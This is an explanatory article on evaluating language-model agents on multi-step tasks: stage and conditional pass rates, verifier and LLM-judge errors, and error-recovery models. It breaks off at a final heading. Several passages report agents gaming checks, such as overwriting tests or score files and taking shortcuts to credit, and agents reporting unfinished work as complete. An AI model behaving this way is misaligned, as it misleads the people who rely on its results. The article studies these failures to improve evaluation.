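# Comparing language models on multi-step agent tasks by stage success rates and failure types

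## How a multi-step task is run, divided into stages and checked

When a language model works as an agent, it proposes a command, a click or an edit, software carries it out, and the model reads the result before proposing the next one. Developers use such agents for work that takes many actions, such as extending a program, changing an airline booking or moving records between office applications. To compare models on such work, evaluators give each one the same task many times. The simplest result is the share of attempts that succeed. A more detailed one also records how far each attempt got and what went wrong in those that failed.

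Checking each stage matters because models with equal overall results can fail at quite different stages. In an invented example, models A and B each attempt the same four-stage task 100 times, and each attempt ends at the first failed stage.

| Attempts that pass, out of 100 (invented) | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 54 | 50 | 45 |
| Model B | 95 | 90 | 85 | 45 |

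Both models complete the task in 45 of 100 attempts. A fails 40 times at the first stage and 15 times over the other three, while B fails 15 times over the first three stages and 40 times at the last. Anyone trying to improve A would begin with how it sets up the work. A company with an employee free to finish the last stage by hand would prefer B, because 85 of its attempts reach that stage successfully, compared with 50 of A's.

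### Runs, turns and stages

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish, and a trajectory is the full record of a run. A turn is one action by the agent and the environment's response. A stage is a part of the task with its own condition for success. Some papers call it a step, subgoal, checkpoint, milestone or round. The harness is the software around the model that feeds it context, carries out its actions and determines when the run ends. A model cannot act without a harness, so *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, describes its results as those of each model combined with its harness. A verifier is a program outside the agent's control that determines whether a run has passed a stage or the whole task. An LLM judge is a language model that does this instead.

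The solve rate is the share of runs that pass the whole task, and it is 45% for both A and B. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k runs, which can be much higher than the solve rate. If runs are independent, a model that solves a task in 45% of runs has a 91% chance of solving it at least once in four. Pass@k therefore suits a user who can try several times and recognise a good result, while the solve rate suits one who will run the agent once.

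A stage is much larger than a turn. In Multi-step SWE a stage is "a complete engineering request, not an agent turn or a tool call", and the agent has two to four hours for each. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets programming tasks of 5 to 15 stages and estimates that a full task takes between about 210 and 1,160 turns, depending on the model. By that estimate, Claude Opus 4.7, the best performer, takes nearly 70 turns per stage. An agent that failed irreparably on 10% of turns would almost never finish a stage of that length, while an agent that fails 10% of stages still completes four in a row in about two-thirds of its runs. Most bad turns can also be repaired. The agent can undo a wrong edit ten turns later, and the stage result will not show the mistake.

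Papers differ in what they mean by "turn". Shen and colleagues call their whole design "multi-turn", meaning that a user makes several requests. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "turn" for a group of tool calls that can run in parallel because none depends on another's output.

### Where one stage ends and the next begins

Designers must first decide how large a stage should be. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds its stages from the real history of seven open-source projects. Published releases were too coarse, since one release can bundle hundreds of interdependent changes. Individual commits (the single changes that programmers save) were too small and uneven, since many only correct a typing error, and their order in time suggests dependencies that do not exist. The paper therefore uses 98 groups of commits, each with one functional purpose.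 The original code for a stage still ranges from under 100 lines to over 1,500, so passing one more stage does not represent a fixed amount of work.

The stages of SWE-Milestone form a graph with 109 prerequisite links, and a stage becomes available once the agent has completed the stages it depends on. Multi-step SWE and EvoCode-Bench use a fixed sequence. A sequence is easier to tabulate, but it forces independent parts of a task into an arbitrary order, so a failure at stage 2 appears to block every later stage. In a graph, a failure affects only the stages that depend on the failed one. However, runs may take the stages in different orders, so evaluators have to compare stages by name rather than position, and "every earlier stage" has to mean every prerequisite.

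Each stage also needs a testable condition, which designers usually base on either the state of the world or a reference list of actions. Shen and colleagues use the state of the world, so any route to the right state earns credit, including one that nobody foresaw. Their instructions describe observable behaviour, and their tests exercise that behaviour without inspecting the structure of the code. Reviewers also check whether a competent solution that differs from the reference would pass each stage.

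Naik and colleagues take the second approach. For each of 580 scenarios in areas such as email and customer service, a language model writes out the expected tool calls with their arguments and order, and an LLM judge compares the agent's calls with that list. This comparison can reveal faults that are not visible in the final state. For example, an agent that cancels an order before checking whether the customer may cancel it can leave the database in the same state as an agent that checked first. But an agent also fails if it uses a different valid sequence of calls. Naik and colleagues removed the scenarios with several equally valid sequences because, during validation, these produced unstable reference lists and inconsistent grading.

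Removing scenarios without one agreed answer makes a mismatch much easier to interpret. But it also limits the results to tasks with a single right way of proceeding, so they don't measure how well a model chooses between several. That may be acceptable for short scenarios like these, which average about two dependent rounds of tool calls. Longer tasks usually allow more orderings, so the same rule would exclude more of the work that agents do.

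There are ways to keep such tasks. *DynSTEER* (2026) describes a method in which a language model drafts several plans for a task and a program discards those that name unavailable tools or contain circular dependencies. Only milestones found in a majority of the remaining plans become stages. This removes steps peculiar to one plan, but an unusual, valid route may still skip a milestone that most plans share. *DoVer* (2025), on debugging multi-agent systems, uses at most five milestones per task, words them without reference to particular tools, and has a language model separately assess any path the milestones do not cover. Using fewer, more general stages penalises unusual routes less but locates failures less precisely.

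### What happens after a failed stage

When an agent fails a stage, the evaluator can end the run, let the agent continue from its faulty work, or replace that work with a correct version and let the agent continue from there. This choice determines what the figures for later stages measure.

In their main measure, Shen and colleagues end the run when a stage fails. They argue that letting the agent continue would mix two abilities, repairing a broken program and maintaining a working one. The drawback is that fewer runs reach the later stages. In the invented example, 50 runs of model A and 85 of model B reach stage 4. Zeng and colleagues let the agent continue after a failure and grade every stage. Every run then gives a result at every stage, but a failure at stage 6 may come from the difficulty of stage 6 or from damage done at stage 2. Separating these causes requires restarting from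 a correct state, which Zeng and colleagues leave to future work.

Shen and colleagues tested models in two ways. In one set of runs, models built on their own code and stopped at the first failure. In the other, they started each stage from the reference solution. Most of the 13 models scored 22 to 40 points higher from the reference solution, even though the score on their own code counted the best of four runs. Of the stages that models failed or never reached on their own code, 57.0% were solvable from the reference solution. The ranking also changed. Claude Opus 4.6 came first from the reference solution, with 78.9, and third on its own code, with 44.0. Deng and colleagues saw a similar fall on SWE-Milestone. Their score, which combines adding new features with keeping old ones working, exceeded 80% from correct snapshots but reached at most 38.03% when agents continued from their own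 code.

Continuing from faulty work seems to be a separate ability. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) took work that one agent had submitted as finished but that failed the hidden tests, and gave it to another agent with the original request and no warning. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of feature requests for existing software, the success rates of five models were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when they started the same tasks from scratch, and the ranking of the models reversed. In 58.9% to 88.2% of the failed DeepSWE runs, the agent returned the work with the same tests still failing. The faulty work came from a different agent, so the size of the drop may not carry over to agents that inherit their own mistakes. The reversal is still a reason not to compare stage results from studies that treat failure differently.

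### State checks, hidden tests and LLM judges

A state check compares the state of the environment after the run, such as a database record, a file or a setting, with what the task requires. Its main strength is that it doesn't rely on the agent's own account. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Veritas* that an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it, and only the database shows whether it did. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set three requirements for such checks. The reference must include every final state that a correct run could reach, the comparison must cover things the agent should have left alone, and the state must be complex enough that a trivial change cannot match it by accident.

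Hidden tests run the agent's program on inputs that the agent has not seen. They suit code, but they catch only the errors that their inputs trigger. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its test inputs but never their shape or memory layout, and Zhu and colleagues found that it overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. The tests must also run where the agent cannot reach them. Zeng and colleagues attacked their own early verifiers and found that a background process could overwrite the score file. They now grade a copy of the work in a separate container.

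An LLM judge can grade what programs cannot easily parse, such as a written answer or the conduct of a conversation. The judge used by Naik and colleagues agreed with human labels on 56 of 60 cases. Other judges have done worse. MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, uses a single judge for all its tasks. When Zhang and colleagues gave that judge identical input twice, its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks. It also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks.

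Agreement between judges is weak reassurance unless they work independently. *TeamBench* (2026) reports a test in which three LLM judges labelled 285 runs as passed or failed. When the judges could see the program's verdict, their Fleiss's kappa was 0.74. (Like Cohen's kappa, this measures agreement beyond chance, but for three or more labellers; 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance level.) When the verdict was hidden, kappa fell to 0.07, so most of the earlier agreement came from seeing the verdict.

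Graders with similar accuracy can err in different directions. In *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of web agents, program verifiers were right on 98.9% of 549 checked cases and a model judge on 98.2%. The two agreed on 93.1% of the agents' runs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, but where they disagreed, the judge alone passed 201 runs and the verifiers alone passed 52. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) reports a similar result for graders that check a list of criteria. Two of them had statistically indistinguishable overall accuracy, but one wrongly rejected about 45 more criteria than the other each time it graded the set. When comparing models, the direction of error matters more than the total, because a lenient grader favours whichever model produces the more plausible failures.

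### How often the checks are wrong

Zhu and colleagues made the first broad check of agent benchmarks in 2025, applying a checklist to ten widely used ones. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended ability, or could not pass even with it. Seven had grading that did not reliably indicate success, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, which simulates customer service, an agent that did nothing passed 38%, because some requests were impossible and the right response was to leave the database unchanged. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, by overwriting the tests. Scores could also be too low. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks, which lowered one agent's score on the browser section by 28 percentage points.

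The 2026 audits suggest that the problem persists in newer benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues tested official verifiers on work of known quality, including the reference solution, the result of doing nothing, and near-misses with one required element wrong or absent. A sound verifier accepts the reference solution and rejects the rest. The table gives their results for four benchmarks graded by programs.

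| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Tasks with a confirmed fault | What the faulty checks do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 | accept wrong work or reject correct work |
| τ²-bench (airline and banking) | 146 | 57 | accept a near-miss, or cannot tell a correct database from an untouched one |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 | give full marks to a reference solution with one block of changes removed |
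| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 | accept a corrupted output file |

The audit could not use another 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, mostly because their reference solutions did not pass in the auditors' environment. Zhang and colleagues also counted only faults they could demonstrate by running an example, so the figures are minimums.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, studied the whole evaluation protocol, meaning the environment, the information the agent can obtain, the scoring and the verification. They checked 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks for shortcuts that earned credit without the intended ability. They found evidence of shortcuts in 67.0% of trajectories on Frontier Science and in 66.7% of tasks on AutoLab. In one AutoLab task, the agent was supposed to discover an efficient sorting procedure, but it submitted the published optimum with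 no sign of a search and received full marks. Where a score without the shortcut was available, scores were inflated by between 0.45 and 1.00. An LLM judge made the initial attributions, which then had to match the trajectory, the submitted work and the grader's record.

Papers on agent evaluation often do not report how reliable their graders are. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 such papers and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. About 80% used a measure that did not fit their design, gave an incomplete one or gave none. This judgement was less stable, and the four raters who coded the papers put the share anywhere from 60.7% to 84.4%. Caban chose the papers to cover known problems, so these figures do not describe the field as a whole.

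Audits differ on whether faulty checks are more often too lenient or too strict. Zhang and colleagues found mostly leniency on Agents' Last Exam, where 91 of the 158 suspected faults that survived review made the check too lenient and 29 made it too strict. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes the reverse for a suite of programming tasks. Of the 28 verifier defects that came to light while the suite was being built, 24 rejected correct work, and the suite's developers had at first blamed the model in all but one case. Some of this difference probably comes from how the auditors looked for faults, since deliberately wrong solutions expose lenient checks, while a review of failed runs can only expose strict ones.

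In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 failed runs from five benchmarks and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. The checker had rejected valid work in 10.7% of the runs, and the task itself was broken in 4.7%. The share of wrong verdicts was 21.7% on WebArena, 17.5% on OSWorld and zero in the 24 runs from WorkArena, which checks specific fields in business records. Most benchmarks had about two dozen runs, so the differences between them are rough. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), human reviewers found that 9 of 168 runs had been wrongly marked as failures.

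### How one faulty check distorts the later figures

An error rate of this size does more harm in a task with several stages than in one with a single verdict, and even one bad check can change a comparison between models. If each stage check wrongly rejects 5% of correct work, independently of the others, 81% of fully correct runs pass a four-stage task and 66% pass an eight-stage task, which is the median length in Multi-step SWE.

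In the invented example, if the check on stage 1 accepts only one way of setting up the work, 20 of A's 40 failures there might be runs that set it up correctly in another way. Because runs end at the first failure, those 20 never attempt stage 2. If they had continued and done as well as A's other runs, A would have passed the four stages in 80, 72, 67 and 60 runs, and would have led B by 15 points instead of tying. If the evaluator lets agents continue after a failure, the 20 runs reach the later stages and the pass counts there are correct, but none of the 20 can count as a solved task. The error is confined to stage 1 only if the evaluator restarts agents from a correct state at every stage.

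A lenient check can make a failure appear at a later stage than the one where it occurred. Suppose the check on stage 3 misses a defect in 40 of B's 85 passing runs, and the defect makes stage 4 impossible. B's true counts are then 95, 90, 45 and 45. The solve rate is unchanged, but the 40 runs failed at stage 3, and B passed stage 4 whenever it reached that stage with sound work. Developers relying on the recorded counts would try to improve B's performance on stage 4 instead of stage 3.

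## Three success rates for each stage and how they relate

Two evaluators with correct checks can report different success rates for the same stage if they divide by different numbers of runs. In the invented example, model B passes stage 4 in 45% of all its runs but in 53% of the runs that reach that stage.

### The rates and their algebra

The stage pass rate is the share of all runs that pass a given stage, whatever happened before it. The on-track rate, written Sₖ for stage k, is the share of all runs that have passed stage k and every earlier stage. The conditional pass rate, cₖ, is the share of runs that pass stage k among those that arrived at it having passed every earlier stage. Every run is on track before it starts, so S₀ = 1, and

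cₖ = Sₖ / Sₖ₋₁

Multiplying the conditional rates of a task with n stages gives

c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ = (S₁/S₀) × (S₂/S₁) × … × (Sₙ/Sₙ₋₁) = Sₙ

because each numerator cancels the next denominator. Sₙ is the share of runs that pass every stage, which is the solve rate. This is arithmetic, so it holds whether or not the stages are independent of each other.

| Conditional pass rate (invented) | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Product |
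|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 90% | 92.6% | 90% | 45% |
| Model B | 95% | 94.7% | 94.4% | 52.9% | 45% |

The product also gives a rough estimate of the solve rate if a weak stage were fixed. If A always passed stage 1, its solve rate would be 0.90 × 0.926 × 0.90, or 75%. If B always passed stage 4, its solve rate would be 85%. The figure for A assumes that the 40 runs now failing at stage 1 would do as well in later stages as the 60 that pass it. They might not, since an agent that misread the task at stage 1 may well misread it again. A's solve rate could be anywhere from 45%, if all 40 failed later, to 85%, if all 40 succeeded. The figure for B needs no such assumption because stage 4 is the last stage. Comparing conditional rates between models carries a similar risk, since the runs that reach a stage differ from model to model.

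In this example each run ends at its first failure, so no run can pass a stage after failing an earlier one, and the stage pass rate equals the on-track rate. The two rates differ when agents continue after a failure, as they do in Multi-step SWE by Zeng and colleagues. In one of its tasks, agents write a tool that executes Ethereum transactions and then update it through 14 versions of the Ethereum rules. Of 36 runs, 15 passed the first stage and 16 the second, so at least one run passed the second after failing the first. Only three runs passed stage 13, but six passed stage 14. Three runs solved the whole task, and these must be the three that passed stage 13. At stage 14 the stage pass rate is therefore 17%, the on-track rate is 8%, and the conditional pass rate is 100%, based on three runs.

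Stage pass rates alone do not determine the solve rate. If agents pass each of two stages in 60% of runs, the solve rate could range from 20%, when no run fails both stages, to 60%, when the same runs fail both. If agents can continue after failing a stage, a paper therefore needs to report on-track rates as well.

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of software features that grow over 2 to 10 stages, reports both the on-track rate, which it calls "survival", and the conditional pass rate, which it calls the "continuation rate". Pooled over ten agents, the conditional rate was between 66.6% and 77.7% at the second, third and later stages, with no downward trend. The on-track rate still fell from stage to stage, but it must fall whenever the conditional rate is below 100%, so the fall doesn't show that later stages are harder.

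FeatureArc also tests the finished feature separately, so solving a task is not quite the same as passing every stage. Of 730 runs, 205 passed every stage and 208 passed the final test. The totals are close because the 11 runs that passed every stage but failed the final test nearly offset the 14 that failed a stage but passed the final test.

### Results from Multi-step SWE

Multi-step SWE is the fullest published example of these rates for current models. Zeng and colleagues assembled 69 tasks with 574 stages in nine programming languages. Each task has 5 to 15 stages, averaging 8.3. In 18 optimisation tasks, agents make parts of a software library faster without changing its output. In another 18, agents add features at each stage, following the releases of a real project. In 20 version-upgrade tasks, agents build something like an interpreter for the Lua programming language and then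 update it for later versions of the language. In the remaining 13, agents move an old application to newer software. Agents start with little or no code in 34 tasks and with an existing program in 35.

Each of the nine models ran every task four times, for 2,484 runs in total. A run passes a stage only if it earns full credit. In an optimisation task, full credit requires correct output and a greater speedup than the reference solution's.

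| Model | Solve rate (95% interval) | Tasks solved at least once in four runs | Stages passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% (11.6–25.7) | 31.9% | 56.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% (9.8–26.1) | 24.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% (5.8–15.2) | 27.5% | 40.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% (5.1–15.9) | 21.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% (2.9–12.0) | 15.9% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6.5% (2.9–10.9) | 15.9% | 35.8% |
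| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.0% (1.1–7.6) | 8.7% | 24.4% |
| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 2.9% (0.4–6.5) | 5.8% | 22.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.4% (0.0–4.0) | 2.9% | 13.9% |

The best model passes more than half of its stages but solves fewer than a fifth of its runs. Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model. The two Claude models have almost the same solve rate, but Opus 5.5 passes more stages and solves more distinct tasks. A larger share of Fable 5.1's solved runs comes from optimisation, where it solves 45.8% of runs, compared with 34.7% for Opus 5.5. On version upgrades, Fable 5.1 solves 1.3% and Opus 5.5 solves 8.8%. Across all nine models, version upgrades had the lowest solve rate, at 2.9%, and optimisation had the highest, at 15.0%.

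Zeng and colleagues divided each task into fifths to compare tasks of different lengths. Claude Opus 5.5's on-track rate fell from 54.7% in the first fifth to 19.2% in the last, and Grok 4.7's fell from 13.1% to 1.4%. For all nine models, the rate fell most steeply between the first and second fifths. Across all models, the on-track rate fell from 34.9% in the first fifth to 9.0% in the last, while the stage pass rate fell only from 40.7% to 27.8%. About two-thirds of the passes in the last fifth therefore came from runs that had already failed a stage. The models did real work in those stages, but the passes can't count toward the solve rate.

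Agents passed 70.2% of the stages that followed a passed stage and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Based on the failure analysis, one reason may be that failing agents usually stopped before time ran out. Only 12% of failed stages came within five minutes of the limit, and for six of the models, the median failed stage used between 24% and 37% of the time allowed. The exceptions were Qwen 3.8 Max and MiMo 2.6 Pro, which used up their time in 39% and 24% of their failed stages, respectively.

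An LLM judge without access to the verifier's results read the agents' final messages from 2,157 stages. In 52% of failed stages, the agent had reported the work complete and mentioned no shortcoming. In another 26%, it had named a failing check or a missing feature but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Only 3% gave time as a reason for stopping, and 19% ended without a final report. When an agent reported completion without reservation, the verifier still failed the stage 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all stages. The size of this difference varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 43% of all its stages and 26% of those it reported complete without reservation, while the corresponding rates for Grok 4.7 were 86% and 82%.

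Many of these agents did test their work, but they tested it against their own reading of the requirements. In a task on web-page layout, a program by Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but sized one class of elements incorrectly. The public tests contained 2 cases of that class, and the hidden tests contained 22. Runs that passed the same stages were more likely to have compared their output with an independent reference, such as the original application. Passing and failing sessions on the same stage last about equally long, so it is unclear whether more time would help. An agent that wrongly treats a stage as finished also starts the next one on faulty code, with no reason to look for the fault.

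### Why one average rate cannot predict the solve rate

If a task has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing them all is pⁿ. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use this formula to illustrate how small error rates accumulate. At p = 0.99, the chance of completing every step falls below one half at 69 steps. They treat the formula only as a baseline, since agents can recover from errors and the result of one step can affect the next.

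On Multi-step SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 passes 56.8% of stages and has a solve rate of 18.5%. Raising 0.568 to the power of 8.3, the average number of stages per task, gives a predicted solve rate of only about 1%. Using each task's actual length raises the prediction to only about 2%. To solve 18.5% of runs on a task of 8.3 stages, an agent needs conditional pass rates that average about 82%.

The error comes from using the stage pass rate in place of the conditional pass rates in the exact product. The 56.8% includes stages that the agent attempted after an earlier failure, when it usually failed again. Those later failures lower p but not the solve rate, because the earlier failure had already ruled out solving the task. Since passes and failures are clustered, more runs finish without a failure than one would expect from the average.

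Some of the clustering comes from differences between tasks. Suppose every task has eight stages, and an agent passes each stage with probability 90% on half of its tasks and 20% on the other half. Its average stage success rate is 55%, so the formula predicts a solve rate of 0.8%. The actual solve rate is 21.5%, nearly all of it from the easier tasks.

Passes and failures also cluster within runs. The nine models together solved 8.7% of runs in Multi-step SWE. If stage results were independent, they would have solved about 0.1%. If each result depended only on the previous one, with the pooled pass rates of 70.2% after a pass and 14.1% after a failure, they would have solved roughly 4.5%. (This estimate uses 40.7%, the pass rate in the first fifth of a task, for the first stage.) Even the difference between 0.1% and 4.5% is not purely an effect of earlier failures, because easy tasks and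 strong models contribute more of the stages that follow a pass.

Wang, Wu and colleagues removed part of that confusion by comparing agents attempting the same stage of the same task. Across all stages in FeatureArc, agents passed the tests for new behaviour 70.2% of the time after a pass and 22.6% after a failure. In the same-stage comparison, the rates were 72.6% and 29.0%, so differences in task difficulty explain little of the gap. Differences between agents may explain more, since the agents that had passed the previous stage were probably stronger. An experiment by Sinha and colleagues, which Wang, Wen and colleagues review, comes closer to showing cause and effect. Inserting wrong earlier outputs into a model's history lowered its later accuracy.

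There has been a similar debate about whole tasks of different lengths. The evaluation organisation METR plots each model's success rate against the time a human needs for the task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per human minute fitted this data fairly well. This is the continuous form of pⁿ, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve and the estimated failure rate for every model fell as the task went on.

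That conclusion may have been premature. Ord noted in 2025 that mixing easy and hard tasks makes the combined curve fall more slowly, even if the failure rate within each task is constant. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that constant, falling and rising failure rates within tasks can all produce exactly the same combined curve. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. In Zhao's model, if the failure rate is constant within each task, two runs of a task both succeed as often as one run succeeds at tasks twice as long. Applied to METR's data, this method gave no evidence of a falling failure rate, and for many of the strongest models it pointed to a rising one.

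This reading holds only if the early steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps on their own. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, doubling the task from 48 steps to 96 lowered success on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Arithmetic chains are not agent tasks, but the experiment shows that p can depend on n.

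Success on long tasks can also fall below the formula's prediction. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of ten models, Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 33.0%, but the model solved only 22.2%. Across all ten models, average success fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, while applying the formula to the 76.3% average gives about 34%. This comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that the shortfall was not general.

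### Allowing an agent to recover

The formula pⁿ assumes that a single error makes the whole run fail. That is correct for stages in Multi-step SWE, where a run that fails any stage counts as unsolved even if the agent later repairs the damage. It is wrong for turns, because agents can repair most bad turns. It can also be wrong for stages when a final test decides the outcome, as in FeatureArc.

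Wang, Wen and colleagues extend the formula with three states. A run is clean, contaminated by an error that the agent can still correct, or irreversibly failed. The table gives the probability of each change of state at every step.

| State before the step | Clean afterwards | Contaminated afterwards | Failed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
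| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here q is the chance of introducing an error, r the chance of recovering from one, and b the chance that contamination becomes irreversible. If Gₜ is the share of runs that are clean after t steps and Xₜ the share that are contaminated, then

Gₜ₊₁ = (1 − q)Gₜ + rXₜ

Xₜ₊₁ = qGₜ + (1 − r − b)Xₜ

with G₀ = 1 and X₀ = 0. Without recovery, the clean share after n steps is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is the old formula with p = 1 − q.

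Wang, Wen and colleagues give an example with q at 0.03 and b at 0.05 over 100 steps. If r is zero, about 5% of runs finish clean and another 6% are contaminated but have not failed. If r is 0.25, about 58% finish clean and about 6% are again contaminated. The rate of new errors is the same in both cases, but the share of clean finishes is about twelve times as high in the second. Two models that make mistakes equally often could therefore have very different solve rates, and counting their mistakes would not explain the difference.

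Fitting this model to real agents requires all three rates for each language model. The first rate is available in any paper that reports conditional pass rates. In FeatureArc, the pooled conditional pass rate after the first stage is 70.1%, so q is about 0.30 per stage.

The recovery rate is harder to obtain, because an agent can pass the next stage without repairing the last one. In FeatureArc, agents passed the new tests in 22.6% of stages after a failure, but in 94.9% of those stages they never noticed the earlier error. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34, which implies an r of about 0.035 per stage. Some of these repairs were probably incomplete, since only 14 of the 525 runs with a failed stage passed the final test. The 14.1% from Multi-step SWE is also a poor estimate of r, because in 88.2% of the failed optimisation stages the output was correct but the speedup was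 too small, so the next stage inherited no faulty behaviour.

The rate r cannot be estimated from collections of failed runs either, because they leave out the runs in which recovery worked and so make r look lower than it is. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 34 of them, some part of the system responded to a problem, typically by retrying or making a new plan, but none of the responses fully removed the error.

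No study discussed here measures b. *Failure as a Process* (2026) separates errors that coding agents recovered from and errors that they did not. It calls the second group unrecoverable, but only in the sense that nobody observed a recovery. A run that ends contaminated may have been beyond repair, or the agent may have stopped one turn before fixing it. Evaluators could help distinguish these cases by saving the state of a run after an error and restarting the agent from it many times. They would need to do this separately for easy and hard tasks, because pooled values of q, r and b would hide the same clustering that makes pⁿ unreliable.

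## Comparing later stages when different runs reach them

A conditional pass rate counts only the runs that reach a stage on track. If a weak model reaches a stage mainly on easy tasks, its pass rate there will look better than it should. This selection effect can be large enough to put two models in the wrong order.

### How the better model can have the lower rate

In a second invented example, with new figures, models A and B each attempt 50 easy and 50 hard tasks once. The table shows how many runs reach the last stage and how many of those pass it.

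| Runs passing the last stage (invented) | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 36 of 40 (90%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Model B | 38 of 40 (95%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 58 of 80 (72.5%) |

B has a higher success rate than A at the last stage on both easy and hard tasks, but a lower rate overall. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. B gets through the earlier stages of hard tasks more often, so hard tasks make up 50% of the runs in which it reaches the last stage, compared with 20% for A. This larger share of hard tasks lowers B's overall rate.

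In general, a model's pooled rate at stage k is a weighted average of its rates on individual tasks:

cₖ = Σₜ wₜ cₖ,ₜ

Here cₖ,ₜ is the conditional pass rate on task t, and wₜ is the share of arriving runs that belong to task t. The weights differ between models because they depend on results at earlier stages. Using the same weights for both models removes the paradox. If easy and hard tasks count equally, A scores 65% and B scores 72.5%. With A's mix of 80% easy and 20% hard, A scores 80% and B scores 86%.

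On-track rates avoid the problem by dividing by all runs. By that measure, A passes every stage in 40% of runs and B in 58%. But these rates also depend on performance at every earlier stage, so they don't show which model is better at the last stage.

Two levels of difficulty may also be too few. The 10 hard tasks on which A reaches the last stage are probably among the easiest of the 50. Suppose B reaches the last stage on the same 10 and passes 8 of them, along with 12 of the other 30 hard tasks on which it reaches that stage. B then leads by 40 points on the 10 shared tasks, compared with 10 points in the table.

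### Longer runs and harder tasks

A similar reversal appears in real data on run length. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that coding agents' failed runs were on average 12.6% to 82.5% longer than their successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. The paper suggests that stopping long runs early could save computation. But hard tasks take more steps and agents fail at them more often, so length may be only a sign of difficulty.

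In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) compared the lengths of failed and successful runs, using 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source Python projects. With all tasks pooled, every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful runs, by 14.0% to 111.9%. When they compared different agents on the same task, failed runs were shorter, averaging 39.6 steps compared with 44.0 for successful runs. This second comparison covered the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, and successful runs were longer on 263 of them.

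Neither comparison isolates the effect of length. The first mixes easy and hard tasks, and all 19 agents took more steps on harder ones. The second mixes strong and weak agents, and the stronger agents tended to spend more of their steps on testing. Holding both the agent and the task constant requires repeated runs, but each agent in this dataset attempted each task only once. Multi-step SWE has repeated runs, and Zeng and colleagues found that its passing and failing sessions were similar in length for the same model and stage, with a median ratio of 1.05. This suggests that most of the link between length and failure comes from differences between tasks and agents, although they measured length in time rather than steps.

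The same caution applies to *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which reports on web-browsing models of three sizes trained on the same data. At every size, success falls as runs get longer, and it falls more steeply on harder benchmarks. The larger models succeed more often and take fewer steps on average, so the paper suggests that efficiency is part of what separates good models from weaker ones. That may be true, but the paper describes no adjustment for task difficulty, and without one, success would fall with run length even if length did no harm. A low step count is also not a general sign of ability, since on SWE-bench Verified the agents that solved a task usually took more steps.

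Failing can also make a run longer. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) studies coding agents that find the right code and still fail. The failure in its title occurred in 21.7% of the shortest quarter of runs and 63.7% of the longest quarter. One form of it, in which the agent makes one confused edit after another, became more common with length. The paper notes that these agents probably ran longer because they were already in trouble. Another form, in which the agent makes a nearly correct fix and then spoils it, occurred in 10% to 11% of runs in every quarter, so there is no sign that limiting length would prevent it.

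### Comparing models on stages that both reach

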